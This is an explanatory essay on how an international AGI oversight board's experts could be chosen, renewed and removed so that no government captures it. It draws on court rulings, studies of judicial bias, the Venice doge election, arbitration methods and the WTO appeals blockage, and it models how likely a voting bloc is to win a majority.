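Courts ruled against the EPA three times in 2020. In February, a federal judge in New York found that the agency hadn't given a reasoned explanation for the ban. In March, an appeals court in Boston let another challenge go ahead, rejecting the agency's argument that judges couldn't review the policy. In April, the appeals court in Washington ruled in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* that the agency hadn't explained why it abandoned its earlier position that grant holders could serve.

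By then, the agency had been choosing advisers under the ban for about two and a half years. The rulings were based largely on its failure to justify the change, so a government that explained a similar rule more carefully might be able to defend it.

A government could do the same to an AGI board with rules that appear to protect the board's independence. It could define frontier labs as private companies only, so that researchers in its own AGI programme had no conflict to declare. It could treat grants from AI safety charities as conflicts while allowing grants from its own ministries. It could also treat former staff of foreign labs as conflicted for life, but former staff of its own labs as conflicted for only a year.

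The best defence is to ask of every source of money whether its provider has a stake in the decision. A government whose own AGI project is before the board has at least as much at stake as a company. An expert employed by that project should therefore be excluded just as an employee of a private lab would be, and an expert with a grant from the ministry that runs it should be recused just as one with a grant from a lab would be. Grants from an independent research council with no stake in the project needn't count, because otherwise hardly any academics would be left.

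The founding treaty should contain these rules, and an ethics committee that doesn't answer to the member governments should apply them. The committee would have to publish its reasons so that people could check whether it treated similar ties alike. Excluded experts would also need a way to appeal. The American scientists could go to court, but an international board may be immune from national courts, so its treaty would have to create a tribunal and require it to rule in time for the expert to take up the seat.

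## Can governments regain control through renewal and removal?

Governments can regain control through renewal and removal, and they may not have to replace anyone. An expert chosen by fair lottery still has a reason to please a government that can refuse a second term. If the government can dismiss members at will, they have that reason from their first day.

The best evidence on renewal comes from international judges. They are formally independent, as the experts on an AGI board would be, but states elect many of them and decide whether they stay. Some courts also publish how each judge voted, so researchers can check whom the judges favour.

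### Do judges favour their own countries?

Judges at the International Court of Justice serve nine-year terms, can stand for re-election and may sit in cases involving their own country. A country with no judge of its own on the bench can appoint one for the case. In a statistical study, *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, Posner and de Figueiredo (2005) found that judges voted for their home state about 90% of the time when it was a party.

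That figure proves little by itself, because some of those states may have deserved to win. The statistical tests are more informative, and gave strong evidence that judges favour both the states that appoint them and states about as rich as their own. Ma and Guo's *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges* examined the court's cases from 2005 to 2016 and again found strong evidence that judges favour their home or appointing states.

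A judge may vote for their own country because they hope for another term, because the government backed someone who already agreed with it, or because people who trained in the same country often see a dispute the same way. The finding about wealth fits a shared outlook better than obedience, since a judge from one rich country has no obvious duty to another.

More recent work has the same difficulty. *Decision Making on the World Court* (Dyevre, 2025) uses the court's non-unanimous votes up to January 2023 to place its judges on a scale, with judges who often vote together close to each other. It then compares their positions with their home countries' positions in UN General Assembly votes. The judges divide along similar lines to the countries, which could result from selection, outlook or ambition.

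Research on the European Court of Human Rights gets closer to separating these causes. *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments* (Voeten, 2007) used judges' dissents to estimate their general outlook and linked it to the ideology of the governments that appointed them. Because a country's legal culture changes more slowly than its governments do, this link points towards selection. A second study of dissents, *The Impartiality of International Judges* (Voeten, 2008), found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to side with their own government, but no sign that judges systematically favoured their country's geopolitical allies.

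### When judges could no longer seek a second term

The European Court of Human Rights has one judge from each member state, who always sits on cases involving the state that nominated them. Until 2010, judges served six-year terms and could seek reappointment. A change to the court's treaty then introduced a single nine-year term, and the ban on reappointment applied immediately to judges already serving.

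Governments had already chosen these judges when the judges suddenly lost the chance of renewal. Their tendency to favour the states that had nominated them then fell significantly. Selection and national outlook can't easily explain this fall, so at least some of the favouritism probably came from hope of another term.

*Judicial independence and impartiality* (Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy, 2023) examined the opinions that judges write separately from the court's judgment. After the change to single terms, judges wrote more of these opinions. More of the opinions criticised the state that had appointed the judge, and fewer defended it. Judges on single terms were also more likely to treat violations as systemic problems and to advise their own state on fixing them. The increase in criticism suggests that judges were less afraid of their governments, though it doesn't show that they were more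 accurate.

Renewable terms can reward good work. Hermansen and Naurin, in *Shaping the Bench*, studied the EU's Court of Justice, whose judges serve renewable six-year terms. They found that where the court distributes its influential positions openly and selectively, judges with more impact are more likely to keep their seats. But ideology also affects who stays, and secret voting doesn't protect judges from losing their seats because of it. Keeping an AGI board's votes secret therefore wouldn't be enough to make renewable terms safe. The same risk applies to the EU's AI panel, whose members depend on the Commission for renewal.

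Governments can still reward loyalty when board members serve only a single term. Stiansen, in *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*, points out that a loyal judge may get another prestigious post afterwards. The problem would be worse on an AGI board that recruited people in their thirties, who would need a job when they left. A cooling-off period before they could work for a member government would help, as it would for jobs at frontier labs, but the board might have to pay them during it.

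Governments can also choose members more carefully when first appointing them. Stiansen and Voeten (2020), in *Backlash and Judicial Restraint*, found some evidence that governments had recently appointed more deferential judges to the human rights court. They found stronger evidence that the court itself had begun to find fewer violations against established democracies that criticised it during negotiations over its reform. Secure terms protect individual members, but the whole board may still hold back if it fears losing its powers or its budget.

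Nine years is also a long time in AI. An expert who joined a board in 2017, when Google researchers first described the transformer design behind today's large language models, would only now be leaving.

### Robert Watson loses the climate panel

A government that dislikes a scientist's work can try to replace them when their term ends. Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist, became chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1997 and wanted a second term. In February 2001, a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo raising the possibility of replacing him at the request of the United States. The US government later backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, and in April 2002 the panel's member governments elected Pachauri by 76 votes to Watson's 49.

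American opposition clearly hurt Watson, but the United States had only one of those 76 votes. Pachauri's supporters could also reasonably argue that both previous chairs had come from rich countries. The panel did not become more cautious in its claims about climate change under Pachauri, and its 2007 report called global warming "unequivocal". Hundreds of scientists write the panel's reports, which limits how much a new chair can change, whereas one replacement on a board of nine could change the majority.

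Under a single-term rule, Watson would have left in 2002 anyway. But future chairs couldn't have taken his departure as a warning.

### The dismissal of 17 vaccine advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends who in the United States should get which vaccines. Its members served overlapping four-year terms, so that no administration would normally replace them all at once. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17. He argued that conflicts of interest had cost the committee the public's trust. His department also said that without the dismissals, the administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028. The overlapping terms would therefore have delayed that majority as intended, but the government avoided the delay because it could dismiss the members.

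Kennedy named eight replacements two days later and added others afterwards. Medical societies sued, asking for the secretary to reconstitute the committee in good faith with all new members, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Court Rejects HHS's Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit* (2026). Granting this request in full would not have reinstated the 17 former members.

On 16 March 2026 a federal judge in Boston, Brian Murphy, suspended 13 of Kennedy's appointments and every vote that the new committee had taken. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026) attributes the ruling to a likely breach of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such committees to have a fairly balanced membership. The academy is the lead plaintiff, so it isn't a neutral source on the merits.

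The government appealed, as Techdirt's *Trump Admin Appeals ACIP Court Ruling* (2026) reported in May. *Medical Groups Urge 1st Circ. To Back Vaccine Panel Freeze* (Muyskens, 2026) reports that the medical groups defended the order in July against claims that the judge had overreached. The appeal judges seem to have doubts about the order. One said at a hearing that he couldn't tell what authority it was based on (Law360, *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*). The case is ongoing.

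The judge's order came nine months after the dismissals. By then the new members had weakened the recommendation on hepatitis B vaccines, a change the judge also reversed. The government could also act without the committee. After the ruling, President Trump signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*.

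According to the plaintiffs, the order also left the committee unable to meet. The effect on an AGI board would depend on its powers. If a project needs the board's approval before each new stage, the project stops when the board can't meet. If the project can continue until the board objects, a government that wants no interference benefits almost as much from a board that can't meet as from a friendly one.

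### How long does it take to gain a majority?

Suppose a board has nine members, each serving a single nine-year term, and one term ends each year. A government gains control of every new appointment but can't dismiss anyone. No current member is on its side, and it needs five for a majority.

With one appointment a year, a government that takes control just after an appointment fills its first seat a year later and its fifth after five years. If it takes control just before an appointment, it fills the first seat immediately and the fifth after four years.

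| Length of term | When seats fall vacant | Wait if control begins just after an appointment round | Wait if control begins just before one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 years | One every year | 5 years | 4 years |
| 9 years | Three every three years | 6 years | 3 years |
| 6 years | Three every two years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 3 years | Three every year | 2 years | 1 year |
| 3 years | All nine together | 3 years | None |

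If a government could gain control of appointments at any time, it would wait an average of four and a half years to appoint a majority of a board with nine-year terms, whether seats fell vacant one or three at a time. Filling one seat a year is still safer, because filling three at a time lets a government with good timing cut the wait to three years. If six-year terms also ended one at a time, every eight months, the longest wait would be three years and four months.

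These waits are shorter if the government already has allies on the board. A fair lottery gives the bloc in the running example three of the nine seats on average, so it needs two more for a majority. Replacing its own members when their terms end gains it nothing, so it gets its majority when two of the other six members have left.

If terms end in random order, the bloc has a 42% chance of a majority after two vacancies, 77% after three and 95% after four, and is certain to have one after five. If there is one vacancy a year and control begins just after an appointment, the average wait for a majority is 2.9 years. The first vacancy gives the bloc a two-in-three chance of a fourth seat, which would let it block decisions that need a two-thirds majority.

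The first nine members would need terms of one to nine years so that later terms end in different years, and the way these terms are assigned would affect how soon the bloc could gain a majority. If its three members got the longest terms, it would need two vacancies, but if they got the shortest, it would need five. The organisers should therefore assign the first terms by lot, as the Statute of the International Court of Justice required for its first judges.

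Staggered terms only delay a government's takeover of a board. The delay is useful against a government that may lose the next election, because its successor will make some of the appointments, but much less useful against one that expects to stay in power for decades.

### Who may dismiss a member, and who comes next?

Protection against dismissal matters most, because long, staggered terms can't keep members independent if a government can end them early. A board still needs a way to remove members who stop attending, hide shares in a lab or commit serious misconduct.

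The treaty should list the permitted reasons for removal, leave out vague ones such as a loss of confidence, and give the decision to someone other than the appointing authority. At the International Criminal Court, the states that elect the prosecutor also vote on removal. At the European Court of Human Rights, only the other judges can dismiss a judge, by a two-thirds majority. The International Court of Justice requires the other judges to be unanimous, so one loyal colleague can block a justified dismissal.

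*Who Can Say No?* proposes letting a simple majority of the other members remove someone from its own small body. That rule would be risky on a board of nine. A bloc with five seats could remove the other four members one by one, because each removal would need at most five of the eight eligible votes. A two-thirds rule would require six votes, so the bloc would need one more. But a bloc with four seats could then protect any of its own members, since only five people outside the bloc could vote for removal. An independent tribunal would avoid both problems, provided that the member governments didn't appoint its judges.

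Governments can also push people out without dismissing them. A government that issues security clearances can withdraw one, and a state employer can recall its scientist from leave. Suppose nine-year terms end one at a time, and one independent-minded member also resigns each year. If the government fills both seats, the five-year wait falls to three years.

A reserve list fixed in advance removes most of this incentive. If the list has the same mix as the pool of 60, pushing out an independent-minded member gives the bloc only about a one-in-three chance of gaining the seat. The organisers should draw the replacement only once the vacancy arises, as with seats that people decline after a lottery. The new member should serve only the rest of the old term, because with a fresh nine-year term, several seats could fall vacant in the same year.

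A reserve list gets out of date as people change jobs, so the independent body that rules on eligibility before the first selection should also check each replacement for new conflicts of interest.

The treaty also has to settle what happens when a term ends and nobody appoints a successor. Letting members stay on, as the American nuclear waste board does, keeps a board running, but the president can then replace them at any time, which leaves them nearly as exposed as members who can be dismissed at will. If a replacement from the reserve list took over automatically, a government couldn't delay appointments to keep members in that position or leave seats empty.

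## Can the methods be combined so that no government controls the result?

Combining the methods can make it very unlikely that one government or bloc chooses the members. In the running example, a large selection committee drawn by lot and voting by ranked ballot would cut the bloc's chance of a majority from 12.6% to 1%. But no combination stops a government from filling the pool with its own people if the rules let it, or from refusing to join the project or pay for the board.

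### What each method leaves open

The table assumes a well-designed version of each method. "Closed" means that a government has no formal way to act at that step.

| Step | Academies | Search committee | Peer election | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the pool | Open | Open | Open, and it also decides who votes | Open, and it matters most here |
| Nominating | Closed if academies choose their own leaders | Closed if anyone may apply | Depends on who may nominate | Closed, since people volunteer |
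| Screening | Open | Closed if governments don't pick the committee | Open | Open |
| Shortlisting | Closed if the academy's list is final | Closed if the committee's list is final | Closed if nobody trims the ballot | No shortlist needed |
| Appointing | Open if a government picks from the list | Open if a government can refuse names or add them | Closed if nobody has to confirm the result | Closed if nobody can refuse the result |
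| Renewing | Open | Open | Closed if only the voters decide | Closed if only a new draw decides |
| Removing | Open | Open | Open | Open |

For each step from nomination to renewal, at least one method can prevent any government from controlling the result. No method does this for the first step, setting the criteria for the pool, or the last, dismissal, so the treaty itself has to fix those criteria and the grounds for dismissal.

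Combining methods helps only if a government has to defeat more than one of them to control the result. If a lottery draws members from a search committee's list, a government that appoints the committee can have the list filled with people it favors, so adding the lottery makes the selection no safer than using the committee alone.

### How Venice chose its doge

The Republic of Venice alternated between lotteries and elections to choose its head of state, the doge. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, members of its Great Council, an assembly of aristocrats, made the choice in ten rounds.

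| Round | Method | People chosen | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot | 30 | – |
| 2 | Lot | 9 | – |
| 3 | Election | 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 | – |
| 5 | Election | 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot | 9 | – |
| 7 | Election | 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 | – |
| 9 | Election | 41 | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Election | The doge | 25 of 41 |

No family could have two members on the same committee, much as the UN panel limits members of one nationality.

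Combining lotteries with elections corrects a weakness in each. Molinari (2018), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, points out that a high voting threshold alone creates strong incentives for bribery. If 60 people vote and a candidate needs 48 votes, 13 opponents can block a candidate but 12 can't, so a single bribe may be worth a great deal. Drawing the voters by lot removes this sharp jump in a bribe's value, because nobody knows in advance which bribes will count. Holding elections between the lotteries gives popular candidates a better chance than a pure lottery would.

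In *Electing the Doge of Venice*, Mowbray and Gollmann (2007) calculated how the procedure would work with two disciplined factions. Their figures imply that a faction with a third of a large electorate would choose the doge about 23% of the time, and one with a fifth about 7% of the time. Under simple majority voting, neither would ever win. In an electorate of 480, a minority of 138 was more likely than not to reach a round in which neither side had enough votes and the two had to bargain.

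The procedure had two weaknesses that an AGI board could easily repeat. One was the person who drew the lots, at first an aristocrat appointed for the task. From 1328 it was the first boy that a particular official saw after praying at St Mark's Basilica on election day. Mowbray and Gollmann observe that a faction could have trained a boy and sent him to the right place at the right time.

Venice also limited the pool in 1297 by restricting which families could sit on the Great Council. 70 of the 75 doges elected through the ten-round process came from families that had a seat that year. The process made it hard for one family to take over, but did nothing to include people outside the aristocracy.

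An AGI board wouldn't need all ten rounds. Mowbray and Gollmann designed a seven-round version that gives almost identical results, and they suspect that much of the complexity served to show the public how seriously Venice took the election.

### Letting rival blocs strike names

In another combination, a neutral agency gives opposing sides a list of candidates, and each side strikes some of the names. Arbitration agencies often choose arbitrators this way. *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2014) finds problems with the usual version and proposes a replacement.

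With five names, each side strikes two and ranks the other three without seeing the other side's choices. The agency appoints whoever has the best combined ranking among the names that neither side struck, and settles ties by lot. If both sides are honest, each gets at least its third choice.

Suppose two rival blocs use this method to choose an AGI board's chair from five experts, P, Q, R, S and T. One bloc ranks them in that order. The other ranks Q above P but otherwise agrees.

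| What the blocs do | Names left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both strike S and T, their last choices | P, Q, R | P and Q tie, and a lot decides |
| The first bloc strikes Q and T, and the second is honest | P, R | P wins |
| The first bloc strikes Q and T, and the second strikes P and T | R, S | R wins |

Each bloc can gain by striking the other's favourite, but if both do it, they get R, whom both like less than P or Q.

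In the proposed replacement, called shortlisting, one side picks three of the five names and the other side chooses the winner from those three. If the first bloc goes first, its best move is to offer P, S and T, and the second bloc then takes P. The side that goes first has an advantage, so a coin toss should decide the order.

De Clippel and colleagues tested both methods on 158 students, who earned up to a dollar in each of 40 rounds depending on which option won. With strike-and-rank, only 26% to 50% of choices were honest, depending on the preferences the experimenters had assigned. When the preferences were like those of the two blocs, 9% of strike-and-rank rounds ended with an option that both players liked less than another, compared with 3% of shortlisting rounds. For a different set of preferences, the figures were 19% and 7%.

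Shortlisting did hardly any better when there was an obvious compromise. When the shortlist left out that compromise, some players chose an option that was bad for both sides, apparently to punish the other player. Students playing for a dollar are weak evidence about how governments would behave, but it's easy to imagine a government doing the same.

Both methods have a more basic limitation for an AGI board, because they are designed to satisfy the two sides. They protect each bloc from the other, but not the board from interests the blocs share. Under strike-and-rank, either of two rival governments can, on its own, exclude an expert whom both want to keep out.

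Striking names also becomes impractical with many governments. If each government may strike two names, the list for each seat must have at least five names when there are two governments and at least 61 when there are 30.

### A council of states beside the experts

Governments can also have a separate body of their own, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested for the UN panel. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a white paper responding to the first UN draft, gives the fullest version of that plan. It proposes a committee of 15 to 20 experts and a separate council of 40 states, which the General Assembly would elect for three-year terms.

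Anyone could nominate candidates for the expert committee. People who currently work in government or industry, or who earn substantial income from consulting for either, could not serve, but former employees could. The Secretary-General would propose a slate, and the council of states would approve it.

The experts would draft the annual report. Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its disagreement, but changing the text would take two-thirds of the votes. This is the plan's best feature, because readers could see which government objected and what the experts had written.

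The council's power over appointments is more troubling. If approving a slate takes a two-thirds vote, as the paper's general voting rule implies, any 14 of the 40 states could block it. The experts would serve renewable two-year terms, so those wanting to stay would soon need the council's approval again. Under the paper's proposal, the council would also settle the final set of experts "in coordination with" the Secretary-General's technology office, which could turn a vote on a slate into bargaining over names.

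Morse and colleagues intend to give states some influence, arguing that "mechanisms of indirect political influence" make the panel's work more likely to be relevant to governments. They also cite the UN's civil aviation agency, where a council of 36 states appoints the body of technical experts. State influence may be acceptable for a panel that only writes reports, but the council's 14-vote veto would be a serious risk for a board that can stop a project.

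### One possible procedure for nine seats

The procedure below is an illustration, not a proposal that anyone has made. Most of its rules come from bodies described in earlier sections.

1. **Open nominations.** The treaty sets the criteria. Anyone who meets them can apply, and academies, universities and governments can all nominate people, as long as no nomination guarantees a place.
2. **Conflict screening.** An independent ethics committee applies the same rules to ties with labs and with government AGI projects. It publishes its reasons and then freezes the qualified pool.
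3. **A committee drawn by lot.** Public lotteries in several countries determine 25 selectors from the pool, with no more than two of any nationality. Selectors cannot become board members in that round.
4. **A slate.** The selectors interview candidates and fill the nine seats by ranked ballot, with no more than one member of any nationality.
5. **A vote only to reject.** The slate takes effect after 60 days unless two-thirds of all member states vote to reject the whole of it. If they reject two slates, new selectors choose a third, which takes effect without a vote.
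6. **Secure terms.** Members serve once, for nine years, and only an independent tribunal can remove them. A lot gives the first nine members terms of three, six or nine years, so that three seats fall vacant every three years.

When 25 selectors fill nine seats by ranked ballot, three votes are enough to win a seat. If the bloc directs eight selectors, about its proportional share, it wins three seats. It needs ten selectors for a fourth seat and 13 for a fifth.

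Even without the nationality cap, the bloc has only a 1% chance of getting those 13 selectors. But it has a 25.8% chance of winning at least four seats, enough for a veto, compared with 34.2% if a lottery fills the board directly. The procedure is therefore much better at preventing a takeover than a veto.

Letting all 60 experts vote by ranked ballot would be safer still, since the bloc would get three seats every time. But using 25 selectors is worth a little more risk because they have time to interview the candidates, while most members of a large electorate would vote for people they had never met. A permanent electorate would also give a government years to organise a faction.

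The ranked ballot also has to work with staggered terms. If one seat fell vacant each year, a bloc with 13 of the 25 selectors would win it every time. When three fall vacant together, the same bloc wins only two. If it started with no seats, it would need to control three rounds in a row to reach five seats, which would take between six and nine years.

### Four ways to attack it

A large committee protects the board only while the bloc has less than half of the pool. The table shows the bloc's chance of a board majority if it packs the pool by adding people to its original 20, with no nationality cap.

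| People the bloc adds | Lottery fills nine seats directly | 25 selectors vote by ranked ballot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 32% | 18% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 64% | 75% |

A larger draw reflects the pool more closely, which hurts the bloc while it is a minority of the pool and helps it once it is a majority. The nationality cap then becomes the main defence. If all the bloc's people come from four countries, it can have at most eight selectors and three seats, however many people it adds. To reach 13 selectors, it would need experts from at least seven countries. The cap does not stop a bloc that already includes that many countries, or a government that can direct foreigners who work in its laboratories.

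**Pressuring the committee.** Once the selectors' names are public, a government knows whom to pressure. With eight selectors of its own, the bloc has to win over two more for a fourth seat and five more for a majority. On a committee of nine that decides by simple majority, a bloc with three selectors would need only two more to fill every seat.

The selectors' ballots should be secret. Venice also sequestered its electors, as Molinari notes in a 2020 version of her paper. Selectors today could meet in one place for a few weeks, but a government could still threaten a selector's job or family afterwards. Such threats work best on a government's own citizens, and the committee can include at most two from any one country.

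When every government has to agree to an appointment, one government can block it repeatedly. World Trade Organization (WTO) members start the selection of appeal judges by consensus, so a single objection prevents it. *US blocks WTO proposal to fill Appellate Body vacancies for 91st time* (Knolle, 2025) reported that 130 members backed the proposal the US blocked. By June 2026 the US had blocked the selection process 98 times, according to *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection Process Again* (Moroses, 2026).

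The WTO's appeals body can no longer function because it has no judges. A government that loses a case can still appeal to it, which leaves most disputes unresolved, as Lester explains in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*. The American objection has some merit. In *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the US trade office (USTR) argues that the system departed from the text members had agreed and was never meant to make new rules. But the consensus rule lets one government shut down the whole appeals body over that complaint.

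The WTO does the opposite with the rulings of its lower panels, adopting each one unless every member agrees to reject it ("negative consensus"). The illustrative procedure follows the same principle with a lower threshold. In a project with 30 member states, 20 would have to reject the slate, so any 11 could save it by declining to reject it.

A coalition large enough to reject slates still couldn't gain much, because it wouldn't choose the next selectors. The chance that at least one of three slates gives the coalition a majority is about 3%. Delay is the greater danger, so the treaty should suspend any step that needs the board's approval until the board can meet.

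The procedure can't fully protect the board from a government that withholds money. The UN General Assembly requires donors to the UN panel to disclose their contributions, but it can't make anyone contribute. Even if an AGI treaty fixed each state's contribution, a government could stop paying. If it had been paying half of the board's budget, a reserve worth two years of costs would cover the gap for four years.

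A reserve for the board would protect its salaries but not the project. A government that hosts the data centres or supplies the chips could still withdraw them, and the reserve would not replace them.

### Independence or participation?

One reason to give governments a say is that a board accepted by neither the United States nor China would oversee very little, however independent its members were. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. Companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

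The board would also need governments to act on its findings. Tony Oweke argues in his Council on Foreign Relations article that a scientific body completely isolated from governments risks becoming irrelevant to them. On the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, governments help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, while experts remain responsible for the evidence. But a full cycle of this process takes the climate panel six to seven years, which is far too long for a board that has to judge new AI systems.

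The case for putting independence first is that governments are among the parties the board has to restrain. A government that is ahead in a race to AGI has a strong motive to choose experts who will let it continue. If it can do so, other countries can't treat the board's approval as evidence that the project is safe. They might then have less reason to join, so too much government influence can also reduce participation.

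Influence over appointments is also harder to detect than influence over decisions. Everyone can see when a government overrules a board, but a government that has chosen experts likely to agree with it may never need to do so.

The UN panel offers some evidence that many governments will accept experts they can't choose individually, although the United States voted against the slate. But the terms were easy to accept because the panel only advises, the resolution limits it to non-military AI, and governments can question its co-chairs up to twice a year. An AGI board would have more power, and it could hardly ignore military uses, because a system that can do most intellectual work can do military work too.

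It would therefore be better to give governments power over the board's decisions than over its membership. A council of states could set the board's budget and remit in advance. It could also overrule the board's decisions by a two-thirds vote, if it published its reasons. The drawback is that the council might overrule the board on the one occasion when stopping the project mattered most. But the experts' warning would be public, and they would keep their seats.

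A powerful government may still refuse to join unless it can choose some of the members. The other governments could offer it a seat for a delegate, openly labelled as such and without a vote on safety decisions. If it insists on choosing the experts, the other governments have to decide whether a board they can't trust is better than none. Such a board might at least learn what is happening inside the project, but it could also give an unsafe project a reputation for safety.
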